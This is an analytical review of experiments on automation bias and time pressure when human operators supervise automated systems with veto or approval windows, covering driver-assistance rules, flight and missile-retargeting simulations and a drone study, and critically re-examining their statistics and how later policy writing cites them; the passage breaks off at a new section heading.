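# Time pressure and automation bias in experiments on operator vetoes

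## Operator vetoes, decision windows and automation bias

An operator veto is an arrangement in which an automated system acts after a set time unless a person stops it. In driver assistance, for example, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), now allows a car to select a lane change, notify the driver and then steer across by itself. A driver who objects has a few seconds to turn the wheel against the movement. The regulation's first version required at least three seconds' notice "where possible" and capped the steering force needed for an override at 50 newtons. Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, gives the minimum under the amended rule as three seconds of continuous warning before the car moves sideways, and calls the arrangement a veto. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed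 wider use of such manoeuvres, including overtaking, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). ETSC objects that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second.

The same regulation also provides for what UNECE calls a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, in which the system proposes a lane change and makes it only if the driver confirms. If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane, whereas in a system-initiated manoeuvre it changes lanes.

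Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, in a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording now in common use, the computer at level 4 suggests one course of action, which the person may carry out or not. At level 5, the computer carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a restricted time to veto and then acts. Sheridan and Verplank's original wording for level 6 gave the person much more time, since it had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Level 5 is approval, which researchers also call management by consent, and level 6 is veto, which they also call management by exception.

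If an operator is distracted, overloaded or asleep, an approval system halts and somebody will notice, but a veto system lets every proposal through, errors included. The record then looks just like that of an operator who checked every proposal and agreed. The value of a veto therefore depends on what operators do in the decision window, the time between seeing a proposal and the moment when the decision can no longer change. The common fear is that people with little time accept more of what a machine proposes, check it less and miss more of its mistakes. Writers who hold this view often cite the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003.

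Experiments can test the fear, but few have given participants a real veto. In one that did, operators controlled simulated drones and had thirty seconds to stop a weapon release. Most have used level 4 automation, in which a decision aid (any system that recommends a decision or an action) makes a recommendation and nothing happens until the participant acts. Applying the results of these level 4 experiments to vetoes requires further argument, because their participants had to press a key to accept bad advice, while an operator with a veto accepts it by doing nothing.

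### Automation bias with no change in the clock

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue without looking for or giving weight to evidence against it. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or in spite of contrary evidence. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. A person may follow a wrong cue because they never look at the other evidence, because they look at it and discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in.

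The standard demonstration is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In the experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. Each student continuously used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight "flights" of just over eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses; the other half had only the instruments. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

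On six events the aid gave no prompt. Skitka reports that the aided students missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed 3.92 of them, or 65%. Only one student followed none. (The report's discussion also gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events, but its own average implies 59%.)

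The aided students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain their errors. Students who felt more strongly that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Over all 100 events in the experiment, the aided students got 88.67 right and the unaided students 83.68, because the aid's help on the many events where it was right outweighed its harm on the few where it was wrong. People still often cite the experiment as proof that an aid makes people worse at their jobs, and the way it was presented encouraged that reading. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented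 the 41%, 3% and 65% figures to the aviation industry as grounds for alarm about cockpit design, and left out the overall score.

The experiment also provides no evidence about the effect of time pressure, because every student had the same ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. The students had no veto, since they pressed the buttons themselves and nothing happened unless they did.

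In a follow-up with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to errors of omission or commission. Telling participants that they must verify every directive did not reliably help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission. Reminding people to check is a weak safeguard even when everyone has the same amount of time to do it.

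Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and gave attention a central role. They found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It can affect experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. This gives a reason to expect problems when operators are busy. Whether a short deadline has the same effect is a separate question, because an operator with only ten seconds to decide may have no other tasks.

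### How people cope with too little time

Time pressure means having less time than a task comfortably needs. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues draw on older research to list three usual responses: people work faster, filter the information, or leave parts of it out. Each could plausibly raise acceptance, the rate at which people follow recommendations, whether right or wrong.

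People who work faster still go through the same steps, but less carefully. They only glance at a gauge that contradicts the aid, and may miss the mismatch. People can speed up only so far, and as deadlines tighten they become less likely to rely on speed alone.

People under pressure filter information by giving most of their attention to whatever seems most important and ignoring the rest. A recommendation is usually the most prominent item on the screen and appears to sum up everything else, so operators naturally ignore the raw readings, even though the aid's mistakes are visible only there.

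Time pressure can increase automation bias most directly by leading operators to skip steps. Verification, which means looking at evidence other than the recommendation before deciding, is easy to skip because operators can decide without it and the decision usually turns out fine. Under a veto arrangement, an operator can skip every step, including the response, and the system will still act on schedule.

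Time pressure need not make operators accept more recommendations. Reading and understanding a recommendation also takes time, and a hurried operator may ignore the aid instead of the gauges. Boussemart and colleagues also cite evidence that people under pressure stick to a familiar way of solving a problem even when it is a poor one. An operator used to working by hand would then use the aid less.

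Experimenters create time pressure in three ways, which affect participants differently. Some set a deadline for the answer and let participants choose how to use the time before it. Others show the evidence only briefly, such as an X-ray image that appears for a moment. Participants may then take as long as they like to answer, but they can no longer check the evidence. Others add tasks, which leaves the nominal time for each decision unchanged but makes participants divide it. Deadlines most closely resemble a veto with a countdown. Extra tasks most closely resemble the work of someone who supervises many automated systems at once, and who may well face countdowns too. Results from briefly shown images are weak evidence about either situation, because participants who follow the aid after the image has gone may have had no better information.

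### When following the machine is sensible

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time. There are two possible answers, equally likely, and the person and the aid err independently. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the odds that the aid is the one in the right are

(0.90 × 0.25) : (0.75 × 0.10) = 3 : 1.

The person should follow the aid. If having less time reduces the person's own accuracy to 60% while the aid's stays the same, the odds in the aid's favour rise to 6 to 1, which strengthens the case for following it. The odds favour the person only if their own check is more accurate than the aid. If it is 95% accurate, for example, the odds are about 2 to 1 against the aid.

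A rise in acceptance under time pressure does not by itself show bias, because a well-informed person with a good aid and little time to look would also accept more often. Wrongful acceptance, meaning acceptance of a wrong recommendation, will rise too, since someone who always follows an aid that is 90% accurate accepts all of its errors and is still right 90% of the time. The 1999 experiment avoids this difficulty because the students knew that the instruments were always right. Once they had read the gauge, they had no good reason to prefer the aid.

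This defence of the operator offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on a veto as a safeguard, because an operator can behave sensibly and still fail to stop anything.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to record more than how often people agreed with the machine. They need separate rates for accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice, because both rise when a person becomes more willing to follow the aid. The rate of accepting wrong advice also gives the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong proposals that the person stops. Researchers also need some measure of verification, such as which gauges the person opened or where they looked, since people can reach the same decision with or without checking. Finally, they need to compare the joint accuracy of person and aid with the accuracy of the aid alone. If the pair is no more accurate, the person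 has mostly added delay.

Skitka's figures allow a comparison between the students who used the aid and the aid alone. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it scored 88.67. They corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but got about five events wrong where the aid had been right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Counting only the corrected errors would suggest that human supervision had worked fairly well.

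Signal detection theory can describe both sides of this trade using two measures. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong proposals from right ones. The response criterion is how much evidence of a mistake the person requires before stopping a proposal.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the share of right proposals that the person stops by mistake, and z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. Suppose an operator with plenty of time stops 80% of wrong proposals and 20% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7, and that time pressure lowers the catch rate to 50%. If the operator now stops only about 5% of right proposals, d′ is about the same. The operator can still tell right proposals from wrong ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to intervene, perhaps because a mistaken stop is disruptive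 or embarrassing. This operator may need a less disruptive way to stop the system, such as a pause that anyone can lift a moment later. If the operator instead still stops 20% of right proposals, d′ has halved. The operator has become worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and a longer decision window might help.

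## Missile retargeting and strike planning with a decision aid

The Tactical Tomahawk was a new version of the US Navy's long-range cruise missile that operators could redirect to a different target after launch. The Navy expected a single strike to involve as many as 128 missiles. It also wanted some of them to circle overhead until a target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that reveals its position only when it starts transmitting. Someone would then have to decide which missile to divert. Nobody had done this job before, because operators could not redirect earlier versions in flight.

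In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tried to work out how much of the decision to automate while the Navy was still designing the system. They drew the decision as a ladder of steps, from noticing the new target, through comparing the available missiles, to giving the order. Automation lets the operator skip some of these steps, so the operator never learns what those steps would have revealed.

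A computer can safely check which missiles have enough fuel and the right warhead, because this means applying fixed rules to a long list. Picking the best of the remaining missiles is harder to automate, because the operator may have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an intelligence agency may expect another target to appear shortly, or one of the missiles may be losing its communications link.

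Cummings and Guerlain worried about a design in which the computer picked the missile and the operator could only approve or veto its choice. An operator who had not compared the missiles might accept the computer's choice even if it was wrong. In both conditions of their experiment, the operator chose the missile, with ranked recommendations in one and without them in the other, so the experiment did not test this concern.

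### Sixty-four students and a paper matrix

Seventy undergraduates from a course on human-machine interfaces at the University of Virginia had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on how to read the display. Six did badly and were excluded, which left 64 participants.

The display was a printed table, or decision matrix. Its rows listed the missiles that could change course, and its columns listed the targets, with the new target's column in red. A shaded cell with a D in it showed where a missile was currently heading. A blank cell meant the missile could not switch to that target. A time in brackets meant it could, and showed how long was left to decide. The student had to find the missiles with a bracketed time in the red column and judge which of them the strike could best spare.

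In the version with recommendations, a circle beside each of three candidate missiles showed how well it suited the new target, from white for a poor fit to solid black for the best. An algorithm ranked the missiles using the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and its target, and how much longer the missile could loiter.

Each student did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the algorithm's recommendations and one without. Cummings and Guerlain balanced the order of the trials. In each trial, the students heard a briefing, looked at a map on the classroom screen and circled a missile on a sheet while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the trial with recommendations also included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

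The times on the sheet were printed, so they did not count down, and the paper mentions no deadline. The students also had no veto, because the aid could not act by itself and a student had to circle a missile to make any choice.

Students decided faster with the recommendations than without them (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The effect was large (partial eta-squared = .374), with the recommendations accounting for about 37% of the variation in decision times not explained by other factors. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly change accuracy (p = .222), but students given a wrong recommendation were less accurate than those given a right one (p = .024).

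Right advice may have helped half of the students and wrong advice may have hurt the other half, which the overall accuracy figure would not show. Gains and losses also nearly cancelled out in Skitka's flight simulation.

Students given wrong advice took no longer to decide than students given right advice. Noticing that the intelligence contradicted the recommendation and resolving the conflict should take extra time, so the lack of any slowdown fits the idea that many of the misled students did not weigh the intelligence at all. This is only a hint, because an average can hide a few careful students and nobody recorded what the students looked at.

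### Whether the accuracy result holds up

Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test for both comparisons of accuracy, and it suits only one of them. The test is for matched pairs of yes-or-no results, as the title of Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, indicates. It ignores every pair in which both results are the same. If b is the number of pairs in which only the first result is right, and c the number in which only the second is right, the test statistic is

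(b − c)² / (b + c).

Every student worked once with the recommendations and once without them, so the two results are paired and the test is appropriate for comparing them. But each student received either right or wrong advice, so comparing the two kinds of advice means comparing separate groups. The analysis of decision times has 62 degrees of freedom, which matches 64 people in two separate groups. For this design, the guide *Choosing statistical test* recommends Fisher's exact test, or a chi-square test if there are more than about 60 people.

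An invented example shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose that 27 of the 32 students given right advice chose the correct missile, and 19 of the 32 given wrong advice did. An ordinary chi-square test gives p = .026 and Fisher's test gives p = .05. McNemar's test would require matching each student in one group with a student in the other, and the result would depend on the matching. The p-value would be about .005 if mistakes were paired with each other as often as possible, and about .06 if they were kept apart.

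The test may actually have compared each misled student's aided answer with the same student's unaided answer. That would be a valid use of the test and would address a more useful question, but the paper describes a different comparison. The reported difference may well be real, but it rests on one aided decision per student and a p-value that could fall above or below the usual .05 threshold under a more suitable test.

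A gap in accuracy between students given right and wrong advice also does not prove bias, since sensible users of an aid would show one too. The students given wrong advice had a harder problem, because they had to combine the matrix with a piece of intelligence that was not on it. Some might have chosen the wrong missile even with no circles on the page. Separating the effect of the wrong advice from that of the harder problem would require students given the same piece of intelligence but no recommendation, and the paper reports no separate accuracy figure for such a group.

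Cummings and Guerlain wrote that the tests did not establish cause and effect for accuracy, but that the results suggested a bias, and that designers should rework the aid or leave it out. They left it out of the next prototype, in which the computer would find the missiles that could reach the new target and the operator would choose among them with no ranking. They planned to reconsider recommendations after seeing how people used the more realistic version.

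This was a reasonable choice for a weapon that did not yet have users. But the recommendations had made people faster, and an operator with only a minute or two to divert a missile might need that help. An aid that saves time could even leave operators more time for checking. The experiment does not show whether they would use the time that way, because none of its participants were short of time.

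*Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004) reports a later experiment at the same university, in which 42 students supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without the matrix. Jones and Guerlain concluded that the matrix was useful, but they could not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. More missiles might well put an operator under more time pressure, but the experiment compared performance with and without the matrix, so it did not measure the effect of a wrong recommendation again.

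### How the Tomahawk experiment became evidence about vetoes

Cummings and Guerlain varied whether students saw a ranking and whether the ranking was right, but not the time allowed or whether the system would act without the student. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about time pressure or vetoes, though later writers have used it in arguments about both.

Noel Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) for governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The short guide sets out five levels of control. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. At level 4, the person has a restricted time to veto the attack. Sharkey considers level 2 potentially acceptable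 and rejects levels 3 and 4.

Sharkey cites the Tomahawk experiment as evidence against level 3, writing that operators using level 3 control were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. But the students in the experiment chose from a ranked list instead of approving or refusing a single proposal, so their task was much closer to his level 2. They were also choosing a missile for a target that somebody else had already selected, so the experiment did not test whether people approve bad targets. The result fits better with another of his warnings, that people given a ranked list of targets may take the one at the top.

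Sharkey then writes that "a short time to veto would reinforce automation bias". He cites no experiment for this, only a general account of fast and slow thinking and the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. A reader who has just read about the Tomahawk result in the paragraph above could easily assume that the result also covers vetoes.

The footnote cites Cummings (2006), *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, an essay on how computer interfaces can weaken a user's sense of responsibility. The essay discusses missiles that operators can redirect in flight, but it does not report the experiment with the 64 students either. It also describes the Patriot shootdowns but dates them to 2004 instead of 2003, an error also found in Sharkey's guide.

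In the same essay, Cummings writes that automation bias is a particular problem when people need help with large, complicated decisions under time pressure, as in military command. She cites her own 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, which summarises the Tomahawk experiment. Although retargeting a missile in flight would be time-critical, the students who did the task on paper all worked under the same conditions, so comparing them cannot show that less time would have made the bias worse.

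Cummings also overstates the result of Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation. She writes that the aided students "almost always" followed wrong instructions, when in fact almost all of them followed a wrong instruction at least once.

The numbering of automation levels has added to the confusion. On the ten-level scale, Cummings and Guerlain classed the matrix without circles as level 1 and the matrix with circles as level 2, at which the computer offers a complete set of options. But their own table puts an aid that narrows the options to a few at level 3, and the circles also came close to level 4, a single suggestion, because they marked one missile as the best. None of the levels that fit the experiment involves a veto. Cummings's 2004 summary labels the levels differently again, and Sharkey's level 3 comes from another scale, on which it means approval. Readers who compare only the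 numbers could conclude that the students had been approving the computer's decisions.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the experimental findings on time pressure as mixed. Some experiments showed more reliance on automation under time pressure and others showed less, and the study suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Policy writing now often treats the effect as settled fact. ARI, an American AI policy group, calls automation bias well documented and says that it "intensifies as decision timelines compress".

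### Ninety seconds to rebuild a strike plan

A 2009 experiment at MIT by Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues did create time pressure. It asked people to plan a missile strike with a program called StrikeView by matching missiles on several ships to a set of missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Beyond that, a good plan covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high chance of hitting, and drew on ships that were due back in port soon. There were more missions than missiles, so no plan could cover everything.

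Participants could build the plan by hand or use an automatic matching tool and then change its plan however they liked. The tool's plans always met the fixed requirements but were usually not the best possible, and the experimenters told participants this during training.

Eighteen people took part, most of them MIT students, but software faults spoiled the data from two. The remaining 16 each planned two strikes, in random order, with five minutes for each. Pilot runs had shown that five minutes was comfortable. In the low-pressure condition, nothing changed during that time. In the high-pressure condition, a message from headquarters reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to redo the plan. The best performer won a $60 gift certificate, which gave everyone a reason to keep improving the plan.

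The tool in this experiment matched missiles to missions only when a participant ran it, and participants who ignored it kept the plans they had made by hand, so nobody had a veto.

Boussemart and colleagues grouped the runs by whether participants called the tool never, once, or at least twice. Under high pressure, the odds of a run being in a higher-use category were twice as great (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42, p = .01).

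Doubling the odds of calling the tool less than doubles the number of people who call it. If half of a group would call it at least once when they had plenty of time, doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 gives two thirds of the group. In a group of 16, that is a rise from 8 people to about 11. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 54% and 77% of the group, so the true effect could be anything from slight to substantial.

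Tool use may also have increased because participants in the high-pressure condition had to make a second plan after the reversal, while those in the low-pressure condition needed only one. Somebody who always began a plan by calling the tool would call it twice instead of once, even with plenty of time. Boussemart and colleagues checked whether the two scenarios were equally difficult by comparing the first three and a half minutes of each, and found no difference in tool use or performance. This rules out an easier scenario as the cause, but it does not separate the effect of time pressure from that of having to start again. To do that, they would have needed a condition in which the priorities changed and participants still had plenty of time left.

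Performance scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to impair performance, or that the extra use of the tool offset the impairment. Their data cannot distinguish these explanations. With only 16 participants, a moderate fall in performance could also have gone undetected.

They also used the record of mouse movements and clicks to identify three common sequences of actions, which together made up about 85% of all activity. In one, the participant chose a criterion, called the tool and then evaluated the match it produced. In the other two, the participant browsed the options and selected from them by hand. None of the three became significantly more or less common under pressure. So although participants called the tool more, there was no clear sign that they had changed their overall approach or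 stopped looking at its matches. However, the measure is coarse, because it counts evaluation as a type of mouse action and does not capture how carefully a person evaluated anything.

Some participants said afterwards that they had refused to use the tool at all. They did not want to depend on an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as less than optimal, and they thought they could do better by hand. Most of them also felt that learning it was not worth the effort. The reversal of priorities seemed to affect these participants most, because they had spent three and a half minutes perfecting a plan that was suddenly wrong.

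Several others said they should have called the tool after the reversal but had been under too much pressure to think of it. For them, time pressure reduced the use of automation when it would have helped most. Boussemart and colleagues think this happened because the training was too short. Participants did better in the early part of their second scenario than in the early part of their first, whichever condition came first, so they were evidently still learning.

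At the other extreme, an experienced US Air Force officer was used to planning flights with a computer, trusted the tool and considered its plans good enough. Participants who worked this way hardly had to change their strategy when the orders changed, since they could get a new plan at once. The best score in the high-pressure condition came from someone who trusted the algorithm and relied on it heavily, but who also improved the plan it produced after the reversal by reassigning two missiles. A count of calls to the tool would not distinguish this participant from one who accepted the whole plan without checking it.

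### Asking for help and receiving a proposal

The StrikeView paper's abstract presents the increase in calls to the tool as its main finding. This increase does not prove that people under time pressure give in to automation bias, because calling for help is a different act from accepting an unsolicited proposal. A person who calls the tool has noticed that they need help and decided that the tool can provide it. They choose when to call, know what they want from the answer, and can discard or alter the result.

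An unrequested proposal may arrive while the operator is busy with something else. The operator must first work out what it is about, then decide how much to check it and whether to agree. The StrikeView experiment could not reveal automation bias in that decision because the experimenters did not plant any wrong plans. It therefore did not measure how often participants would accept or catch a wrong plan.

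The difference between requesting a tool's help and vetoing its proposals matters most for people who freeze. Suppose four out of sixteen operators are too overwhelmed to act in the last 90 seconds. In an experiment like StrikeView, they make no calls to the tool and are recorded as not relying on automation, but with a veto they would count as accepting every proposal. If time pressure makes some people use a tool more and causes others to freeze, a count of requests for help will understate how often proposals would go through when silence means consent.

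A veto would also affect the participants who refused to use the tool. In StrikeView, refusing took no effort, and they carried on by hand. If the system had carried out its own plan at the end of a countdown, they would have had to stop it each time and then produce an alternative in time. Some might have done so out of conviction, but others, with 90 seconds left and a half-finished plan, might have accepted the computer's plan.

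Neither Tomahawk study can show how people would behave in that position. Cummings's laboratory came closer to it in its simulation with four drones.

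## Thirty seconds to stop a simulated weapon release

In the simulation, one person was in charge of four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a report for Boeing, describes the experiment, and *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) gives a shorter account. Three of the twelve participants had a real veto, because the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless they stopped it. The other nine had to fire the weapons themselves.

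The drones flew without help. Each took off with a route, a list of targets and a short time slot for attacking each one, and together they had 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. The operator repaired the plan when something disrupted it, such as a new target, a new danger area or a fault that forced a drone to return to base. One screen showed a map and the controls for changing routes. The other showed each drone's status and schedule, along with a chat window. Commanders used the chat to send orders and information. About every two minutes, they also used it to ask a question that tested how well the operator was keeping up.

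Participants used one of four versions of the schedule. The "manual" version was a table of times, and the "passive" version was a colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes. The "active" version added warnings about periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggestions for which targets to postpone. In all three, participants had to press one button to arm a weapon and another to fire it. The "super active" version had the plain timeline, but the computer armed and fired the weapons.

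Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. It showed the target, a countdown and the planned action, and let the operator cancel it. With two boxes for each of 19 targets, a mission that went to plan would produce one about every 47 seconds.

Nearly all of these proposals were correct. The wrong ones came from a few targets that commanders withdrew during the mission. A red chat message with a warning sound announced each withdrawal, but the computer did not act on it and would still attack the target unless the operator intervened. The operator had to notice the message, find the drone assigned to the target, and either delete the target from the drone's route or cancel the attack when the box appeared.

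Nothing in the box distinguished a withdrawn target from a valid one, so an operator who had missed the chat message could study the box for the full 30 seconds without finding a reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues also note that commanders usually withdrew a target only shortly before the attack was due. The operator therefore had from the message's arrival until the shot to make a correct veto, regardless of the time shown on the countdown.

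### Whether the thirty seconds were real

The simulation ran about four times faster than real life to fit a strike lasting several hours into half an hour. If the countdown clock had also run four times faster, a 30-second countdown would have lasted only seven and a half seconds.

Mitchell and colleagues sped up the drones but not the clock. Their appendix shows one session in 12 steps, with screenshots taken roughly every two minutes. The clock readings run from 12:00:59 to 12:23:04, an average of two minutes between steps, so the clock kept real time and the thirty-second countdown gave the operator thirty real seconds.

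The faster drones still made the job harder, because they reached their next targets sooner, which left less time between problems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this made the workload more realistic, since their task was otherwise simpler than a real strike.

### Seven wrong targets at high tempo and one at low

Nine of the 12 participants were air force officers or in officer training, and none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two sessions with the same version of the schedule. One session had seven unexpected events and the other had 13, some of them less than a minute apart. Session order varied between participants. The busier session created time pressure by adding tasks, while the veto countdown stayed the same.

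Participants destroyed seven withdrawn targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter sessions (p = .034). However, the busier sessions also gave each person more opportunities to make this mistake, nominally three rather than two, so the error rates were about 19% (7 of 36) and 4% (1 of 24). If a mistake had been equally likely at every opportunity, at least seven of the eight would have fallen in the busier sessions about one time in ten. The result is consistent with busy operators letting more errors through, but it is weaker evidence than the published p-value suggests.

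The comparison between the four versions is even weaker. The manual group destroyed the most withdrawn targets, the veto group came second, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest, but the differences were far from significant (p = .878). There were only eight errors in total so, given this ranking, the veto group made at most three.

With three people in each group, even a perfectly consistent difference would have been hard to establish. If every person with the veto had made more errors than every person with the passive version, a standard two-sided rank test on one score per person would have given p = .10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three separate the scores completely. One inattentive participant could also account for most of a group's errors.

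The veto group's three members had nominally 15 opportunities to stop an attack on a withdrawn target, and Mitchell and colleagues counted 13 occasions on which members correctly cancelled arming or firing. If each occasion involved a different withdrawn target, the group caught about 87%, which looks respectable but is very uncertain. Even if all 15 opportunities were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%. The true number of opportunities also varied, because a drone had to reach a withdrawn target before attacking it.

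The operators used the veto box for only five of the 13 cancellations. In the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation well and were not just clicking on boxes. Another possible reason is that the message sometimes arrived before the box, so deleting the target was the first remedy available.

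### What happens to a neglected drone

Some participants became overwhelmed in the busier sessions. One coped by concentrating on some drones and ignoring the rest, leaving a drone circling for more than seven minutes. Another tried to manage all four at once and missed more targets. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that concentrating on fewer drones for a while was the better strategy.

That strategy carries a different risk when the computer can fire. In the other three versions, a drone circled its target until the operator gave an order, so a neglected drone missed its targets but did not attack the wrong ones. In the version with a veto, a neglected drone that arrived on time would attack the next target on its list, even if commanders had just withdrawn that target.

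The manual group's record is surprising because its members could have avoided every wrong attack by doing nothing, yet they armed and fired at withdrawn targets more often than anyone else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had developed a routine for scanning the table and followed it too automatically. The operators were also very busy and had little time between a withdrawal and the attack. These explanations could also apply to the veto group, so its errors do not necessarily show excessive trust in the computer.

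### How the conclusion became stronger

When discussing the veto group's errors, both publications say only that the errors "may be a case of automation bias". But in the abstract and conclusion of the shorter paper, Cummings and Mitchell write more firmly, from the same data, that operators with the veto "exhibited evidence of automation bias". Their discussion of bias compares the veto group only with the passive and active groups, leaving out the manual group, which made the most errors.

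The summary of the Boeing report also exaggerates when it describes the wrongly destroyed targets as friendly. Commanders had taken those targets off the list. Where the report defines these errors, it mentions firing on friendly forces as an example of how serious such errors can be in real operations.

The argument for bias depends partly on the veto group's high scores for situation awareness, which measure how well operators understand what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If the operators understood the current situation and still let wrong attacks through, complacency would be a natural explanation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators saw changing routes as their own job and firing as the computer's.

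But the awareness scores may overstate how much this group understood. The score for understanding the current situation had two components, one of which was the time drones wasted circling at missed or withdrawn targets. A computer that fires on time reduces this waste regardless of how much the operator understands. The two publications also give different sources for the scores. Mitchell and colleagues say they discarded the answers to the chat questions and used observers' ratings instead, because the two did not agree. Cummings and Mitchell report the same p-values but attribute the scores to the chat questions.

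The veto group also took as long to answer the chat questions as the manual group, and longer than the other two groups. Automating the firing had apparently not freed much of the operators' attention. Mitchell and colleagues think the operators had to work harder to keep track of events because they were no longer carrying out the attacks themselves.

Identifying automation bias would have required a record of whether operators read each withdrawal message and checked it against the planned attack. An operator who never saw the message, one who forgot it and one who assumed the computer had dealt with it would all wrongly accept the attack. The publications also do not report how often operators stopped valid attacks, so readers cannot calculate the operators' sensitivity or response criterion.

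The stakes were also low. Operators lost 45 points for destroying a withdrawn target, the same number they earned on average for destroying a valid one. They therefore gave up about as many points by wrongly stopping a valid attack as they lost by letting a wrong one through. With a real weapon, the two errors would rarely be equally serious.

Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unsuitable for weapons, even though it gave the best overall performance. They consider it more acceptable for tasks such as reconnaissance, where a wrong action does less harm. This is a reasonable precaution, but the experiment did not show that requiring approval would be safer, because it did not test that. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because they considered it similar to the version with the veto. However, level 5 requires the operator's approval, so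 a neglected drone would not have fired.

### Vetoes compared with approval

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared operator approval with an operator veto in a 2002 experiment in which one person controlled up to four simulated aircraft during a search for targets. According to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, approval gave clearly better performance than either a veto or manual control. Cummings and Mitchell add that approval gave the best situation awareness, but that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues found no difference. Neither summary mentions varying the length of the veto window.

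Cummings and Mitchell criticise both experiments for applying one level of automation to several kinds of work. Flying an aircraft, choosing its route and using its weapons or sensors are separate jobs, and a veto might help with one but cause trouble in another. In their own experiment, they kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the automated help with scheduling and attacks.

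They also present their results as a contrast with the 2002 finding, because they treat the active version as the closest match to approval and the active group performed worst. The match is poor. The active version suggested postponing targets to spread out the work, and left all the firing to the operator. Its users then had to ask headquarters for each delay. The probability that headquarters would agree was

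1 − e^(−t/450),

where t was the number of seconds between the request and the deadline. A request one minute ahead had about a 12% chance of success, and one five minutes ahead about 49%. Participants knew only that earlier requests were more likely to succeed. Those with the active version often kept asking until they got the delay, and neglected the drones while they did so.

Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, blame the display for much of this. The display emphasized future conflicts without showing how uncertain they were or what new problems a delay might cause. This is a useful warning about advice that takes up an operator's time, but it does not show how well people approve or reject an attack.

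### Five seconds to reject a change of altitude

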